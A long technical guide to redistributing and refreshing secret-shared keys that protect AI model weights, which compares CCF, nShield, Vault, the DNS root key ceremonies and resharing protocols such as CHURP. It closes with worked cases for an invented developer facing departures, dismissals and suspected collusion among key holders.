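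Members govern the service by signing proposals and votes, which go into the public part of the log. A program called the constitution decides which proposals pass, and the default one requires a strict majority of members. Microsoft's *Adding New Members* sets out how someone joins:

1. The existing members vote to register the newcomer's certificate and public encryption key.
2. The newcomer inspects the service, including its constitution and the nodes it trusts, and signs a hash of its current state.
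3. The service makes the newcomer an active member and issues them a share.

A member who registers without an encryption key can vote but gets no share.

Microsoft's *ccf::ShareManager Class Reference* lists the operations that create shares. One issues shares of a new ledger secret, which happens when members vote to rekey the ledger. Another, called a shuffle, issues new shares of the current secret to all active members entitled to one. Members can also vote to change the threshold, which requires new shares because existing ones keep the old threshold.

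The key stays inside the nodes throughout. The nodes encrypt the ledger secret under a wrapping key, split the wrapping key, encrypt each share to its member, and record the results in the ledger. No quorum of old holders has to contribute shares, so three members who refuse to cooperate can't block a change that the constitution allows. Members vote by signing, and the power to vote is separate from the power to open the ledger.

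Because of this separation, fewer members may be needed to lower the recovery threshold than to meet it. Suppose five members set the threshold at four and keep the default constitution. Three of them can vote to lower it to one, because Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* allows any value from one up to the number of members with shares. In its example of a vote to rekey the ledger, the service acts as soon as enough ballots arrive, which leaves the other two no time to object. Once the service has issued the new shares, any holder with a copy of the ledger could open it alone. To prevent fewer than four members from getting around the threshold, the constitution must also require four votes to change the threshold, to approve new software for the nodes, and to amend the constitution itself.

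Former members are harder to exclude. The service records every encrypted share in a ledger that nobody can edit, so anyone with a former member's private key can still decrypt that member's old share. A quorum of former members with a copy of the ledger can recover the secret that was in use when they left. A shuffle doesn't change that secret, so they can also read later entries until the current members rekey. After that, they can't read new entries, but they can still read everything from before the rekey.

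### nShield: administrators hold the higher authority

Entrust's nShield is a family of *hardware security modules*, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and use them internally. Smart cards hold the shares. The administrator card set protects an archived copy of the module's master key, called the Security World key. Operator card sets protect particular keys for everyday use. Each set has its own *K*-of-*N* rule.

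Replacing the administrator cards requires inserting a quorum of the current ones. Entrust's *Replace the ACS* explains that the module then loads the secret protecting the archived copy of the master key, creates a new secret, shares it among the new cards, and uses it to protect a new archived copy. The master key doesn't change, so this is a kind of rewrapping. Entrust's racs tool, which replaces the cards, can't change the *K*-of-*N* rule. The administrators must then copy the updated file to every machine in the group, or they may lose administrative access to the machines that don't have it.

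According to Entrust's manual, an attacker with a quorum of the old cards and a copy of the old files from the host computers could re-create all the keys that existed at the time. With a current backup as well, the attacker could reach keys that the organisation created after replacing the cards. Entrust therefore recommends erasing the old cards as soon as the new set exists, and its step-by-step instructions put this after a check that the new cards and their passphrases work. This is easier with physical cards than with shares on phones, because administrators can collect and count the cards.

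Holders of operator cards, by contrast, don't control their own replacement. According to Entrust's *Replace OCS and softcards*, administrators with a quorum of their cards can move keys from one operator set to another, and the new set may have a different approval rule. The rocs procedure requires the administrator cards and the new operator cards, but not the old operator cards, which may be lost. This is close to what a board would want, because administrators can remove uncooperative operators.

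If administrators can replace operator cards, the operators' rule is no stronger than the administrators' rule. Suppose a developer requires three of five operator cards to unlock its weights but only two of three administrator cards to replace them. A thief with access to the module then needs only two administrator cards. The developer can prevent this by leaving operator card replacement disabled when it first sets up the Security World, but then nobody can recover keys from a card set that has lost too many cards. It has to make this choice during setup, before it knows who its operators will be.

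### Vault: a quorum of shares starts the change

HashiCorp's Vault is server software that stores passwords and keys in encrypted form. After a restart, Vault cannot decrypt its data until a quorum of holders, by default three of five, enter their shares. HashiCorp's *operator rekey* describes how to replace the shares and change the quorum rule. The server must already be running and unlocked, and a quorum of current holders must enter their shares again. Vault then generates a new master key, splits it, and re-encrypts what the old key protected. HashiCorp's older documentation explains that the quorum prevents a single malicious operator from replacing the master key.

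The nearest thing to a change order is the command that starts the procedure. Whoever runs it chooses the number of shares, the threshold and, optionally, the public keys that will encrypt the new shares. Vault gives each attempt a random identifier, which holders must supply with their shares, tying each share to one attempt. The identifier shows only which attempt a holder is joining, so each holder still has to check that the attempt has the agreed threshold and the right people's public keys.

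In practice, the public keys should be mandatory. HashiCorp's *Rekeying & rotating Vault* describes how Vault prints the new shares in the terminal of the last holder to enter a share. Without encryption, that person sees all the new shares and could keep enough of them for a quorum. The same page recommends an optional check that the new shares work before Vault switches to the new key, a precaution that a handover between holders also needs.

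Vault also had a flaw that let people cancel a change without authorisation. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-11 Vault Vulnerable to Recovery Key Cancellation Denial of Service* (2025) explains that the server didn't require a login for rekey operations because it relied on the holders' shares to authenticate them. An attacker without any share could cancel a rekey in progress and reset the number of shares. HashiCorp fixed this in version 1.20.0. The attack exposed no key, but it shows why starting and cancelling a change need their own authorisation.

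Rekeying does not replace the key that encrypts Vault's stored data. That takes a separate operation called rotation. As with other kinds of rewrapping, anyone with a quorum of old shares and an old backup can still decrypt data written after the rekeying, until somebody rotates that key.

Vault can also unlock itself with a key held in a cloud service or a hardware module. The holders then have "recovery keys" instead, and HashiCorp's *How to rekey vault recovery keys when using auto unseal* explains that these can authorise operations but can't decrypt the master key. If the cloud service fails, even all the holders together can't open Vault. Holders type in recovery keys just as they would shares of a split key, but recovery keys are only an approval system. Anyone who wants a split key to limit what administrators can do should check which kind they have.

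### The DNS root key: a sealed bag and witnesses

The domain name system (DNS) translates internet names into network addresses, and signatures that depend on a single root key protect its answers from forgery. The key stays inside hardware modules at two sites in the United States, each of which also keeps encrypted backups. Seven volunteers from outside the organisations that run the system each hold a share of the key that decrypts the backups, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires five shares to recover that key. Other volunteers control the hardware in normal use, where three of seven are required.

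IANA, which manages the root, decides who holds the shares. Its security staff keep the list, organise handovers and take a yearly inventory in which every holder must prove they still have their share. A policy committee must approve any deviation from the rules. IANA also publishes the names and service dates of current and former holders on its page *Trusted Community Representatives*, along with a pool of twelve vetted substitutes. This publicity makes sense for a system that needs worldwide trust, but an AI developer has less reason to name its holders, since doing so could help thieves target their homes.

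Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a share doesn't change when its holder resigns. The departing holder brings the share in its tamper-evident bag. An administrator and a witness check the bag's serial number and pass the bag to the successor, who checks the seal. The other six holders don't need to attend, and nobody has to activate any hardware. The departing holder is excluded only if they never opened the bag, so the procedure relies on the seal in the way that redistribution relies on erasure. The procedure treats a recovered share as compromised if IANA can't establish that nobody tampered with it.

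These arrangements were tested when Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who had held a share since 2010, died in April 2021. At ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), Kim Davies, the head of IANA, described the search for his share. Kaminsky had properly kept its location secret, so neither IANA nor his family knew where it was. After months of enquiries and probate, the family flew to New York and had a bank's safe deposit box drilled open, and the bag inside was still sealed.

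Six shares were still enough to recover the key. Davies explained that IANA chose to search because issuing a fresh set would have required all seven holders to travel during the pandemic. Since then, IANA has asked holders to name emergency contacts. According to its *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, it also expects them to bring their cards in for testing or replacement every five years. At a ceremony in April 2024, IANA replaced two of the share holders and issued new credentials. An employer is less likely to lose touch with its holders' families, but it should still keep a secure record of where each holder stores their share.

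The volunteers have no contractual duty to IANA, so it can't compel them to attend a ceremony. An AI developer has much more leverage over its employees, so it can arrange handovers more easily. That leverage also makes employees a weaker check on the executives who can dismiss them, so a developer that wants an effective check may want some holders from outside the company.

### Trusting one machine or a quorum of people

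| Method | Who must authorise the change | Where the key is meanwhile | Can the approval rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution among holders | A quorum of old holders | Nowhere in one piece | Yes |
| CCF | By default, a majority of members | In the memory of protected servers | Yes |
| nShield administrator cards | A quorum of the current cards | Inside the module | Not with the racs tool |
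| nShield operator cards | A quorum of administrator cards | Inside the module | Yes |
| Vault | A quorum of current holders | In the server's memory | Yes |
| DNS root, passing on a share | IANA, with the old and new holders | Inside hardware modules | No |

A machine that has the key can make new shares without the holders sending each other subshares or checking commitments. In CCF, nobody needs to bring an old share either. The machine can also refuse any change that lacks the right signatures and record the changes it makes. When people redistribute a key among themselves, a quorum of them can agree to skip both the signatures and the record.

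The drawback is that one flaw can expose the whole key. Howard and colleagues assume that the hardware, its manufacturer and the code inside it are all trustworthy. An attacker who defeats any one of these may need no shares, whereas stealing a key from people who are redistributing it requires compromising a quorum of devices. The machine also holds the key for longer than a handover lasts. CCF's nodes keep the ledger secret in memory all the time because a running service needs it. But a developer's wrapping key may protect dozens of models that nobody has loaded for months, and keeping that key on a permanently running server exposes all of them.

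The contrast is weaker if all the holders use the same app, because one malicious update can expose every share. Holders can at least choose software from different suppliers, which is difficult with a central service. A supplier can also withdraw a product. Microsoft is ending support for its managed version of CCF and advises customers to move to another of its services.

Rules can be enforced without putting the key in one place. In Oasis, a blockchain network, a committee of servers holds key shares and periodically hands them to a new committee. The network's configuration sets the schedule, and an access policy determines which machines the committee will serve. A developer could do something similar with human holders by keeping its change orders in a shared log and having each holder's device check them before taking part in a redistribution.

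For a developer worried about departing staff, lost cards and outside thieves, a hardware module with well-run card sets is probably enough, and is much easier to operate correctly. A developer that wants to restrain its own administrators or executives should be reluctant to rely on a machine whose software they can change. If it does rely on one, approving new software should take at least as many people as using the key.

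## When holders are many, offline or dishonest

Simple redistribution suits a few colleagues who can phone each other. It works if every member of the chosen old quorum sends their subshares, every new holder replies, and everyone sees the same broadcasts. If someone drops out or cheats, the group identifies them or starts again with a different quorum. When the holders are a hundred servers belonging to different companies, the group can't resolve these failures by phone, and trying one quorum after another could take far too long.

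Cryptographers have designed automatic protocols for such groups, called *dynamic-committee proactive secret sharing*. These protocols refresh a key and move it to a new group in one operation, and still work if a limited number of holders in each group cheat or disappear.

### An attacker in both groups at once

During a handover, both the old and new groups are active, so an attacker may control holders in each. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) assumes the worst case for an *m*-of-*n* rule, in which the attacker has compromised *m* − 1 holders in each group. Under a 3-of-5 rule, that gives the attacker up to four devices.

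If departing holders pass their shares straight to successors, an attacker who controls less than a quorum in both the old and new groups can still collect a quorum across the two. *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP*, a Hacking Distributed blog post by the protocol's designers, gives an example in which A2 and A3 leave a 3-of-5 group and hand their shares to B2 and B3. The attacker controls A1 and A2 in the old group and B2 and B3 in the new one. A2 and B2 have the same share, but A1, A2 and B3 have three different shares, which make a quorum.

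Desmedt and Jajodia's subshares keep the key secret from this attacker as long as the compromised devices follow the protocol, because each sender picks a new random curve. CHURP works even if devices cheat, and it needs few messages in a large group. It raises the threshold during the handover. A 3-of-5 rule becomes 5-of-5, so the attacker's four devices are one short, and the rule returns to 3-of-5 at the end.

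### CHURP on a small case

The trick is to hide the key in a formula with two variables, *x* and *y*, whose value is the key when both are zero. In the *x* direction the formula is an ordinary Shamir curve for the normal threshold. In the *y* direction it has twice the degree. For a 2-of-3 rule, that means a line in *x* and a parabola in *y*, for example

B(x, y) = 42 + 10x + 3y + 2xy + 5y² + xy² (modulo 97).

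Each holder keeps a slice of the formula, with *x* fixed at their own number:

holder 1: 52 + 5y + 6y²

holder 2: 62 + 7y + 7y²

holder 3: 72 + 9y + 8y²

The first number in each slice is the holder's ordinary share, so any two holders can use the key as before.

Now holder 3 leaves and Femi takes position 3. First, holders 1 and 2 each work out their slice at y = 1, 2 and 3, and send each result to the person in that position. Each recipient then draws a line through the two numbers they receive, which gives them a slice of the formula in the other direction.

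| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Femi |
|---|---|---|---|
| From holder 1 | 63 | 86 | 24 |
| From holder 2 | 76 | 7 | 49 |
| Line through the two | 50 + 13x | 68 + 18x | 96 + 25x |

Maram and colleagues call these lines *reduced shares*. At x = 0 they equal 50, 68 and 96, which lie on a parabola in *y*, so recovering the key from them takes all three: 3·50 − 3·68 + 96 = 42. An attacker who controls both the departing holder 3 and Femi has one slice and one line, which fit every possible key and so reveal nothing about it.

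Next, the three new holders refresh their shares. They jointly make shares of zero on a random parabola, say 4y + 6y², and get 10, 32 and 66. Each uses their number as the constant term of a line with a random slope, say 20, 5 and 30, and adds the line to their reduced share. The results are 60 + 33x, 3 + 23x and 65 + 55x.

Finally, to switch back, each holder evaluates their new line at x = 1, 2 and 3 and sends each result to the person in that position. Each recipient fits a parabola through the three numbers they receive. This parabola is their new slice, and its value at y = 0 is their new ordinary share.

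| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Femi |
|---|---|---|---|
| From holder 1 | 93 | 29 | 62 |
| From holder 2 | 26 | 49 | 72 |
| From Femi | 23 | 78 | 36 |
| New share | 30 | 18 | 6 |

Any two of the new shares recover the key; for example, 2·30 − 18 = 42. The old holders then erase their old slices, and the new holders erase their reduced shares. Until then, the remaining old holders can keep using the key.

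### When somebody cheats or stays away

In the full CHURP protocol, every number comes with a short proof that the recipient checks against commitments. The protocol was built for blockchains, so the holders post a hash of the commitments on one, where everyone sees the same hash. The commitments are the same size whatever the threshold, but they depend on a one-time setup that produces a secret, and anyone who keeps that secret can make false numbers pass the check.

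CHURP therefore has three versions. The fast one detects cheating but can't identify the cheater. If a check fails or a message doesn't arrive, the holders move to a slower version that sends everything through the blockchain and can expel the cheater. A further check that doesn't rely on the setup shows whether the setup has failed. If it has, the holders switch to a third version that tolerates cheating by fewer than a third of them, instead of fewer than half.

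These limits are hard for a small group to meet. The fast version needs 2*m* − 1 new holders to take part, which is all five under a 3-of-5 rule. The handover is guaranteed to finish despite *m* − 1 cheats only if 2*m* − 1 old holders are also present, so a 3-of-5 group loses that guarantee if one employee has already left and won't help. A group that tolerates two cheats and expects a fifth of its holders to be gone before each handover needs at least six holders.

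CHURP can also change the threshold. To raise it, the new holders refresh the shares using a polynomial of higher degree. To lower it by one, the old holders simulate two extra members, who follow the protocol honestly and whose shares are public, and the new holders incorporate those public shares into their own.

### Holders who may only be slow

CHURP's fast version relies on deadlines, and its slower versions assume that the blockchain publishes every message within a fixed time. In *Long Live The Honey Badger* (2023), Yurek, Xiang and colleagues object that a protocol with deadlines has to eject a holder who temporarily loses connection, and can then tolerate one fewer dishonest holder.

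*Asynchronous* protocols, which work however long messages take, tolerate fewer dishonest holders. Suppose two of five holders may be dishonest. A device can't wait for more than three answers, because the two dishonest holders may never reply. But the two that haven't replied may be honest but slow, in which case two of the three answers came from dishonest holders. If at most one holder is dishonest, the device can wait for four answers, and at least three of them will be honest. In general, these protocols require that fewer than a third of the holders be dishonest.

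Schultz designed *mobile proactive secret sharing* in 2007 for this setting. He argued for replacing holders, instead of only refreshing their shares, because an attacker who breaks into a server can steal the private keys by which other servers recognise it. Reinstalling the software removes the attacker from the machine, but the attacker still has those keys, so the repaired machine needs a new identity and might as well be a new server. He also wanted to replace servers that show no sign of trouble, because an attacker can keep compromised machines behaving correctly until there are enough of them to take the key.

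In Schultz's protocol, one server acts as coordinator and picks which old holders' contributions the group will use. The others agree on the choice and replace the coordinator if it misbehaves. Schultz also dealt with an attacker who cuts a server off and, without breaking into it, tricks it into revealing its secrets. The defence needs signing keys that change over time, so that a key stolen today can't sign messages that appear to date from an earlier period. Yurek and colleagues point out that the agreement step makes progress only while messages arrive reasonably promptly, so the protocol is not fully asynchronous.

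CHURP's designers implemented the fast version of Schultz's protocol to compare traffic. Their formulas, about 226*n*² + 325*n* bytes for CHURP and 53.7*n*⁴ for Schultz's protocol, give these totals when nobody cheats:

| Holders | Cheats CHURP tolerates | CHURP traffic | Cheats Schultz's protocol tolerates | Traffic in Schultz's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 7 KB | 1 | 34 KB |
| 15 | 7 | 56 KB | 4 | 2.7 MB |
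| 100 | 49 | 2.3 MB | 33 | about 5 GB |

The difference decides whether a hundred servers can refresh daily. For 15 people it is the size of a photograph.

Maram and colleagues timed a CHURP handover among 100 servers at 2.92 seconds within one region and 4.54 seconds across several continents. With 1,001 servers in one region, it took about three minutes. These tests used a trusted server in place of the blockchain. At the time, each write to Ethereum would have added about 15 seconds.

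### Fully asynchronous protocols

Yurek and colleagues adapt Desmedt and Jajodia's steps to work without deadlines. Each old holder splits their share among the new holders, using a method which guarantees that if one honest recipient gets a valid subshare, every honest recipient eventually will. The new holders then vote on which old holders' subshares to combine. A new holder's device supports a proposed list only after it has received valid subshares from everybody on it. The vote meets the requirement, noted earlier, that all the new holders combine subshares from the same old quorum.

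The protocol also lets a group set the number of shares needed to use the key separately from the number of dishonest holders it can tolerate, which Shamir's scheme usually ties together. Ten holders, three of whom may be dishonest, can adopt a rule as strict as 7-of-10. A thief then needs seven shares, and three silent holders can't block the other seven. Moving 1,000 keys between groups of ten under the strict rule took each member about 7,700 seconds of computation on one laptop core, compared with 24 seconds for a version that needs only four shares. Neither version slowed down when three holders in each group crashed.

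*DyCAPS*, by Zhang, Hu and Chen, is another asynchronous protocol that tolerates cheating by just under a third of holders. *PlainDrop* (2026) describes a simpler design with the same limit. In tests with up to 100 servers, it finished on average 37% sooner than DyCAPS and 67% sooner than the protocol of Yurek and colleagues.

Some newer protocols are fast when things go well and fall back to a slower procedure when they don't. *Optimistic Asynchronous Dynamic-committee Proactive Secret Sharing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; IEEE security symposium 2026) describes one whose traffic grows with the square of the group size if everyone is honest and messages are prompt, and with the cube otherwise. They estimate that it needs 19 to 100 times less traffic than Yurek and colleagues' protocol in the good case and 8 to 14 times less in the worst. On Amazon's cloud, handovers took between 1.9 and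 8 seconds for groups of 4 to 64 servers. The main version needs a trusted setup, though they also propose two ways to avoid one.

### Moving thousands of keys together

A service that looks after many customers' keys can spread the work of a handover across all of them. The fastest recent protocols do this with a mask, a random number that nobody knows. In the toy example, the old holders have shares 52, 62 and 72 of the key, 42. Suppose the mask is 80 and both groups receive shares of it. The old holders' shares of the mask are 89, 1 and 10, and the new holders' shares are 13, 43 and 73.

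Each old holder adds their two shares, which gives 44, 63 and 82. The old group then reveals the sum of the key and the mask, 2·44 − 63 = 25. This number is safe to publish, because the mask could be anything. Each new holder subtracts their share of the mask from 25, which leaves 12, 79 and 49. These are shares of the original key, since 2·12 − 79 = −55, which is 42 modulo 97.

The group builds the mask from random numbers that several holders contribute, so no dishonest holder knows it. But a dishonest holder might give the two groups shares of different numbers. *GoSSamer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also at the 2026 IEEE symposium, catches this by having each group reveal a random combination of the numbers shared with it, hidden by one extra random number. If the two groups received shares of different numbers, their results match only with negligible probability.

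Yurek and colleagues had already used masks for batches, but their commitments take a lot of computation. Xing and colleagues use only hash functions and symmetric encryption. They moved 30,000 secrets between two 31-server groups in 71.8 seconds, compared with 1,417.9 seconds for the older protocol. With ten servers in each group, they reached 1,994 keys a second, compared with 85. Bandarupalli, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally and Communication Efficient Batched Asynchronous DPSS from Lightweight Cryptography*, use similar tools and moved 100,000 secrets between groups of 112 servers in under a minute.

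GoSSamer's speed in batches is little help to a developer with one wrapping key. Each handover has a fixed overhead however few keys it moves, and the overhead per key is low only with hundreds of keys, even with ten servers. GoSSamer's lack of public-key commitments may matter more for a symmetric wrapping key, since an attacker has no commitments to save and attack later with a quantum computer.

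They are also very new and easy to get wrong. *A Note on "Linear-Communication ACSS with Guaranteed Termination and Lower Amortized Bound"* (Ji, Li and Song, 2026) showed that an asynchronous sharing protocol accepted at Eurocrypt 2026, a leading cryptography conference, is insecure. Existing protocols with deadlines require membership to stay fixed during the several rounds of a handover. In *Fully Dynamic Verifiable Secret Sharing and its Application to DPSS*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) proposed a protocol that would have let membership change in every round, but they withdrew the paper 23 days after posting it. Resharing without a quiet period is therefore not yet ready to build on.

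### Groups that need no handover

*Silent threshold encryption* avoids resharing. Each person generates their own private key and publishes a public key with some extra data, called a hint. Anyone can then choose a group and combine its members' published data into one encryption key, without the members exchanging messages. When the group changes, a quorum of the old group decrypts the weight key and somebody encrypts it to the new group. The only new data to store is a small ciphertext for each weight key.

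*Practical Silent Threshold Signatures and Silent Threshold Encryption for Dynamic Committees* (He, Zhou and colleagues, ACM CCS 2026) gives the first silent threshold encryption scheme for groups drawn repeatedly from a large pool. With about a million registered people and groups of 1,024, each person spends 97.5 seconds making a hint, which they do only once. In the matching signature scheme, combining the members' signatures takes 0.145 seconds. The paper's first version had a serious security flaw: a malicious member could register a key built from other people's keys so that parts of them cancelled out. The November 2026 revision fixes this by making everyone prove that they know their own private key.

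When staff change, the method amounts to rewrapping and has the weakness described earlier, that old encrypted weight keys can still be opened. It also makes erasure harder. Suppose Ana and Ben leave a 3-of-5 group with a copy of the old ciphertext. They need one more private key to open it, and Caro, Dev and Eve can't erase theirs because they use the same keys for the new ciphertext. To lock the leavers out, the three would have to generate new private keys and hints after every departure and destroy the old keys. Redistribution requires the same kind of erasure. Feng, Gao and colleagues also say in *Practical Asynchronous Distributed Key Reconfiguration and Its Applications* that a leading silent signature scheme produces signatures 11 times larger than the usual kind, and that silent encryption has similar performance problems. These problems would rarely matter to a developer who opens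 a model once a day.

### Which groups need these protocols

Networks of servers already reshare live keys. The Internet Computer, a blockchain that runs software on groups of independent servers, reshares each group's signing key as servers join and leave, without changing the group's public key. Drand, a public source of random numbers run by a set of organisations, does the same when its membership changes, so users can keep checking its output against one public key. Web3Auth and Lit Protocol split their users' private keys among servers and refresh the shares. Web3Auth's network has about ten servers, with about 22 planned. In tests at those two sizes, Xing and colleagues moved 10,000 keys in 9 seconds and 45 seconds respectively.

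Such networks need the stronger protocols because their members may be strangers, their servers can fail without warning, and a stalled handover can stop the service. Even so, few designers plan for unlimited message delays. Feng and colleagues found in January 2025 that none of the 30 largest blockchains used a fully asynchronous method for reaching agreement.

A group of 5 to 15 staff needs very little of this. Moving an 8-of-15 key to 15 new people takes 120 subshares, or about 4 kilobytes, so there is no need to reduce traffic. An asynchronous protocol would lower the number of dishonest members a group of five can tolerate from two to one. The group can already identify a liar using commitments to the individual shares, and the signed handover record does the job of CHURP's blockchain.

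The answer changes if the holders are servers. A developer might place shares on ten machines across several data centres and cloud companies, and the machines would jointly unlock a weight key whenever a computer loads a model. They would refresh their shares every week without supervision, and a network fault could cut off several at once. An asynchronous protocol that tolerates three faulty or dishonest machines out of ten is worth its complexity here, preferably in software that other organisations already run and try to break.

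## Departures, promotions and new approval rules, case by case

Quillhaven is an invented AI developer. Five employees, Ana, Ben, Caro, Dev and Eve, hold its ElGamal wrapping key under a 3-of-5 rule. Each keeps one share on a company phone, with no backup. Quillhaven records commitments to all five shares, and a phone sends subshares only when it receives a change order signed by three directors.

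Each case below starts from this position, except the promotion, which concerns a second key. The counts include the value a sender keeps on their own phone.

| Event | Procedure | Senders | Values sent | Old shares that must go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned departure | Redistribution, 3-of-5 to 3-of-5 | Three old holders | 15 subshares | 3 of 5 |
| Dismissal, share not returned | Refresh without the leaver | The four who stay | 16 update values | 3 of the other 4 |
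| Promotion into a second group | Redistribution under the committee rule | Two security staff and one committee member | 18 subshares | 3 security shares, or both committee shares |
| Board decision | Redistribution, 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 | Three old holders | 27 subshares | 3 of 5 |
| Three resignations together | Redistribution before they leave | The two who stay and one leaver | 15 subshares | 3 of 5, including a leaver's |
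| Suspected collusion by a quorum | New wrapping key, new weight keys, re-encryption | Five new holders | 25 values to create the key | Erasure doesn't help |

### Ana leaves and Femi succeeds her

Ana gives two months' notice, and Quillhaven chooses Femi to replace her. Ben, Caro and Dev are the best senders. Because they are staying, three of the 15 subshares never leave their phones, and Ana has no subshares to delete.

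The handover should still happen before her last day. The four who stay can make the three required erasures without her, but if she hands in her phone, all five old shares can be erased. She can also replace a sender who drops out.

An auditor can check this without seeing a share. The file should contain the change order, three commitments from each sender, five receipts with the same handover number and hash, the results of three test decryptions, the signed record, and the erasure confirmations, with the serial number of Ana's phone. The auditor can combine the senders' first commitments and compare the result with the public wrapping key that Quillhaven's systems use. The dates should show that nobody erased anything before the record was complete.

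An auditor can just as usefully start from the personnel department's list of leavers and job changes and look for a change order for each name. If Ana has no order, nobody has dealt with her share, and an auditor who reads only the existing orders won't notice.

### Quillhaven dismisses Dev, who keeps his share

Dev says he has lost his phone. Quillhaven can't tell whether that is true, so it has to assume he still has the share.

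Ana, Ben, Caro and Eve refresh their shares without him. They generate 16 update values and send 12 of them to one another. At least three of the four must then erase their old shares and the update values.

The directors can sign the order the day before, and the holders can run the refresh while Dev is in the meeting where he learns of his dismissal. That leaves him very little time to approach anyone.

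Quillhaven could instead redistribute directly to a successor, using 15 subshares, but it is unlikely to have a vetted replacement ready on the day of a dismissal. The refresh leaves a 3-of-4 key, which has a higher lockout risk. Once Quillhaven has chosen Gus, three holders can use the procedure for rebuilding a lost share to create one at an unused position, such as 6. Gus gets a share on the current curve, the rule becomes 3-of-5 again, and no one has to erase another old share.

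The auditor should give no weight to Dev's signed statement that he deleted the share. The auditor should rely instead on the other four holders' confirmations and the time of the third erasure, because before that erasure Dev needed only two allies. Quillhaven should also keep a register of shares it can't account for and the period each belongs to, since only shares from the same period combine.

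### Ines joins the committee

Quillhaven protects its unreleased models with a second wrapping key. The rule for that key requires two of four security staff and one of two oversight committee members. Ines, Jonas, Kemal and Lucy hold the security shares, and Marta and Noor hold the committee's. The board promotes Ines to the committee to replace Marta.

It would be a mistake for Marta to pass her number to Ines, though that is the quickest handover, because Ines would then hold a share in both groups. She could open the key with just one of Jonas, Kemal or Lucy, although the board meant to require three people.

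The holders should redistribute the whole key, with Otis taking Ines's place in security. Two security staff and one committee member each send six subshares, for a total of 18. Afterwards, the old holders must delete either three of the four old security shares or both old committee shares.

Replacing only the security shares would be less safe, because the committee's number would stay the same. Ines would still have that number and her old security share, so she could complete the key with any old security share that Jonas, Kemal or Lucy had failed to erase. Redistributing the whole key also changes the committee's number, and Ines's old share does not work with the new one.

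If Quillhaven can't spare Ines from security, it could require three of the four security staff instead of two. Ines and two colleagues would then form a quorum of three, but any quorum in which she doesn't act for the committee would need four people. If Quillhaven instead leaves her old security place empty, the security part becomes 2-of-3 and the move takes 15 subshares.

Commitments and test decryptions can't reveal that one person holds shares in both groups, because Ines's two phones would look like two people. The auditor has to match each device's public key to an employee number and check that no number appears in both groups. The same check should apply to temporary replacements, such as a security holder who sits on the committee while Noor is on leave. It should also include the directors who sign change orders, since a holder who joins them counts towards both ordering a change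 and carrying it out.

### The board wants five approvals out of nine

The board decides that at least five of nine people must approve each use of the main key. All five current holders stay and four others join. Three of the original holders each send nine subshares, for a total of 27 subshares, or 864 bytes.

Each sender must now publish five commitments instead of three, and the auditor should count them. Testing takes five decryptions. To allow for two dishonest new holders, Quillhaven needs at least seven receipts before anyone erases an old share, and it may as well wait for all nine.

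Any three of the original five holders can use the key until three of them have erased their old shares, even if the minutes say that the new rule applies from 1 March. Three holders who dislike the change could continue to use the key under the old rule by secretly keeping their old shares. The auditor should therefore record the date of the third credible erasure as the date the rule changed, and check that the backup wrapping key and the signatures on change orders now require five people too.

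The new rule is stricter and also less likely to lock Quillhaven out. If each share has an independent 5% chance of being unavailable, the risk of a lockout falls from 0.12% to about 0.003%. But somebody has to reach five people for every approval, and departures will be almost twice as frequent with nine holders as with five.

### Ana, Ben and Caro resign together

On Monday, Ana, Ben and Caro announce that they are leaving on Friday to found a company. After Friday, the three of them will still have a quorum, but Dev and Eve, who are staying, will not have one.

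The leavers' phones have to stay intact until the new holders have passed their tests. If Quillhaven cut off the leavers' access and wiped their phones that afternoon, as many companies would, it would destroy three of the five shares and lock itself out of its own models.

Dev, Eve and one of the three leavers, say Ana, redistribute the key to Dev, Eve, Femi, Gus and Hana. Each sender makes one subshare for each of these five, 15 in all. If Ana refuses, or sends a subshare that fails the checks, Ben or Caro can replace her. If all three leavers refuse, Quillhaven has to rely on a server that still has each model in memory, or on a backup wrapping key. An employment contract can require holders to take part in one handover during their notice period, which may help, though a court is unlikely to enforce this before Friday.

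Dev and Eve can supply only two of the three erasures, so at least one must come from someone who is leaving. If the shares could not have been copied off the phones, collecting one leaver's phone is enough, though Quillhaven should collect all three. If the shares could have been copied, Quillhaven should replace the wrapping key and re-encrypt the weights, because the leavers may keep a working quorum permanently.

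Redistribution should come first even when Quillhaven intends to replace the key. It takes an afternoon and gives the new group access, so they can move every model to the new key over the following weeks without the leavers. Starting with the models would require the leavers to approve each decryption before Friday.

The auditor should find a complete handover record dated before the last day, and phone wipe dates after it. The auditor should also find a written decision on whether to replace the key, made by someone other than the three leavers.

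### A quorum may have colluded

Quillhaven's logs show that Ana's, Ben's and Caro's phones together approved a decryption that nobody had requested. Whoever controlled the phones may have the wrapping key itself, and if so, new shares of it would not stop them from using it.

Five new holders, none of them suspects, create a new wrapping key together. Each picks a random curve, calculates one value from it for each of the five, keeps their own and sends the other four. Each then adds up the value they kept and the four they received. The key is the sum of the curves' heights at x = 0, which nobody ever calculates. This takes 25 values, 20 of which are sent between people, and the holders must check the number of commitments here too. The operators then give every model a new weight key, wrap it under the new public key and re-encrypt the weights.

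Dev and Eve need the old weight keys to re-encrypt the files, but they are one share short. Models already loaded in a server's memory don't need to be decrypted. For the others, one suspect has to approve the decryption. The risk is limited because the weight key goes to the machine that combines the results, not to the suspect's phone, and if the suspicion is correct, the suspect could open the file anyway. The suspect can still sabotage the result, so Quillhaven should test each re-encrypted file before deleting the original.

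Investigators will probably want the suspects' phones kept intact, which would keep operators from erasing the old key shares as usual. Once every model has been re-encrypted under new keys, those shares can open only old copies, so operators should delete every old copy they can find.

For each model, the auditor should compare hashes of the encrypted weights from before and after the incident. If they match, Quillhaven has only rewrapped the weight key. The auditor should also look for systems that still use the old public key, because the suspects could open any new model those systems produce. The file should list any copies the operators know about but couldn't reach.

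### How often this would happen

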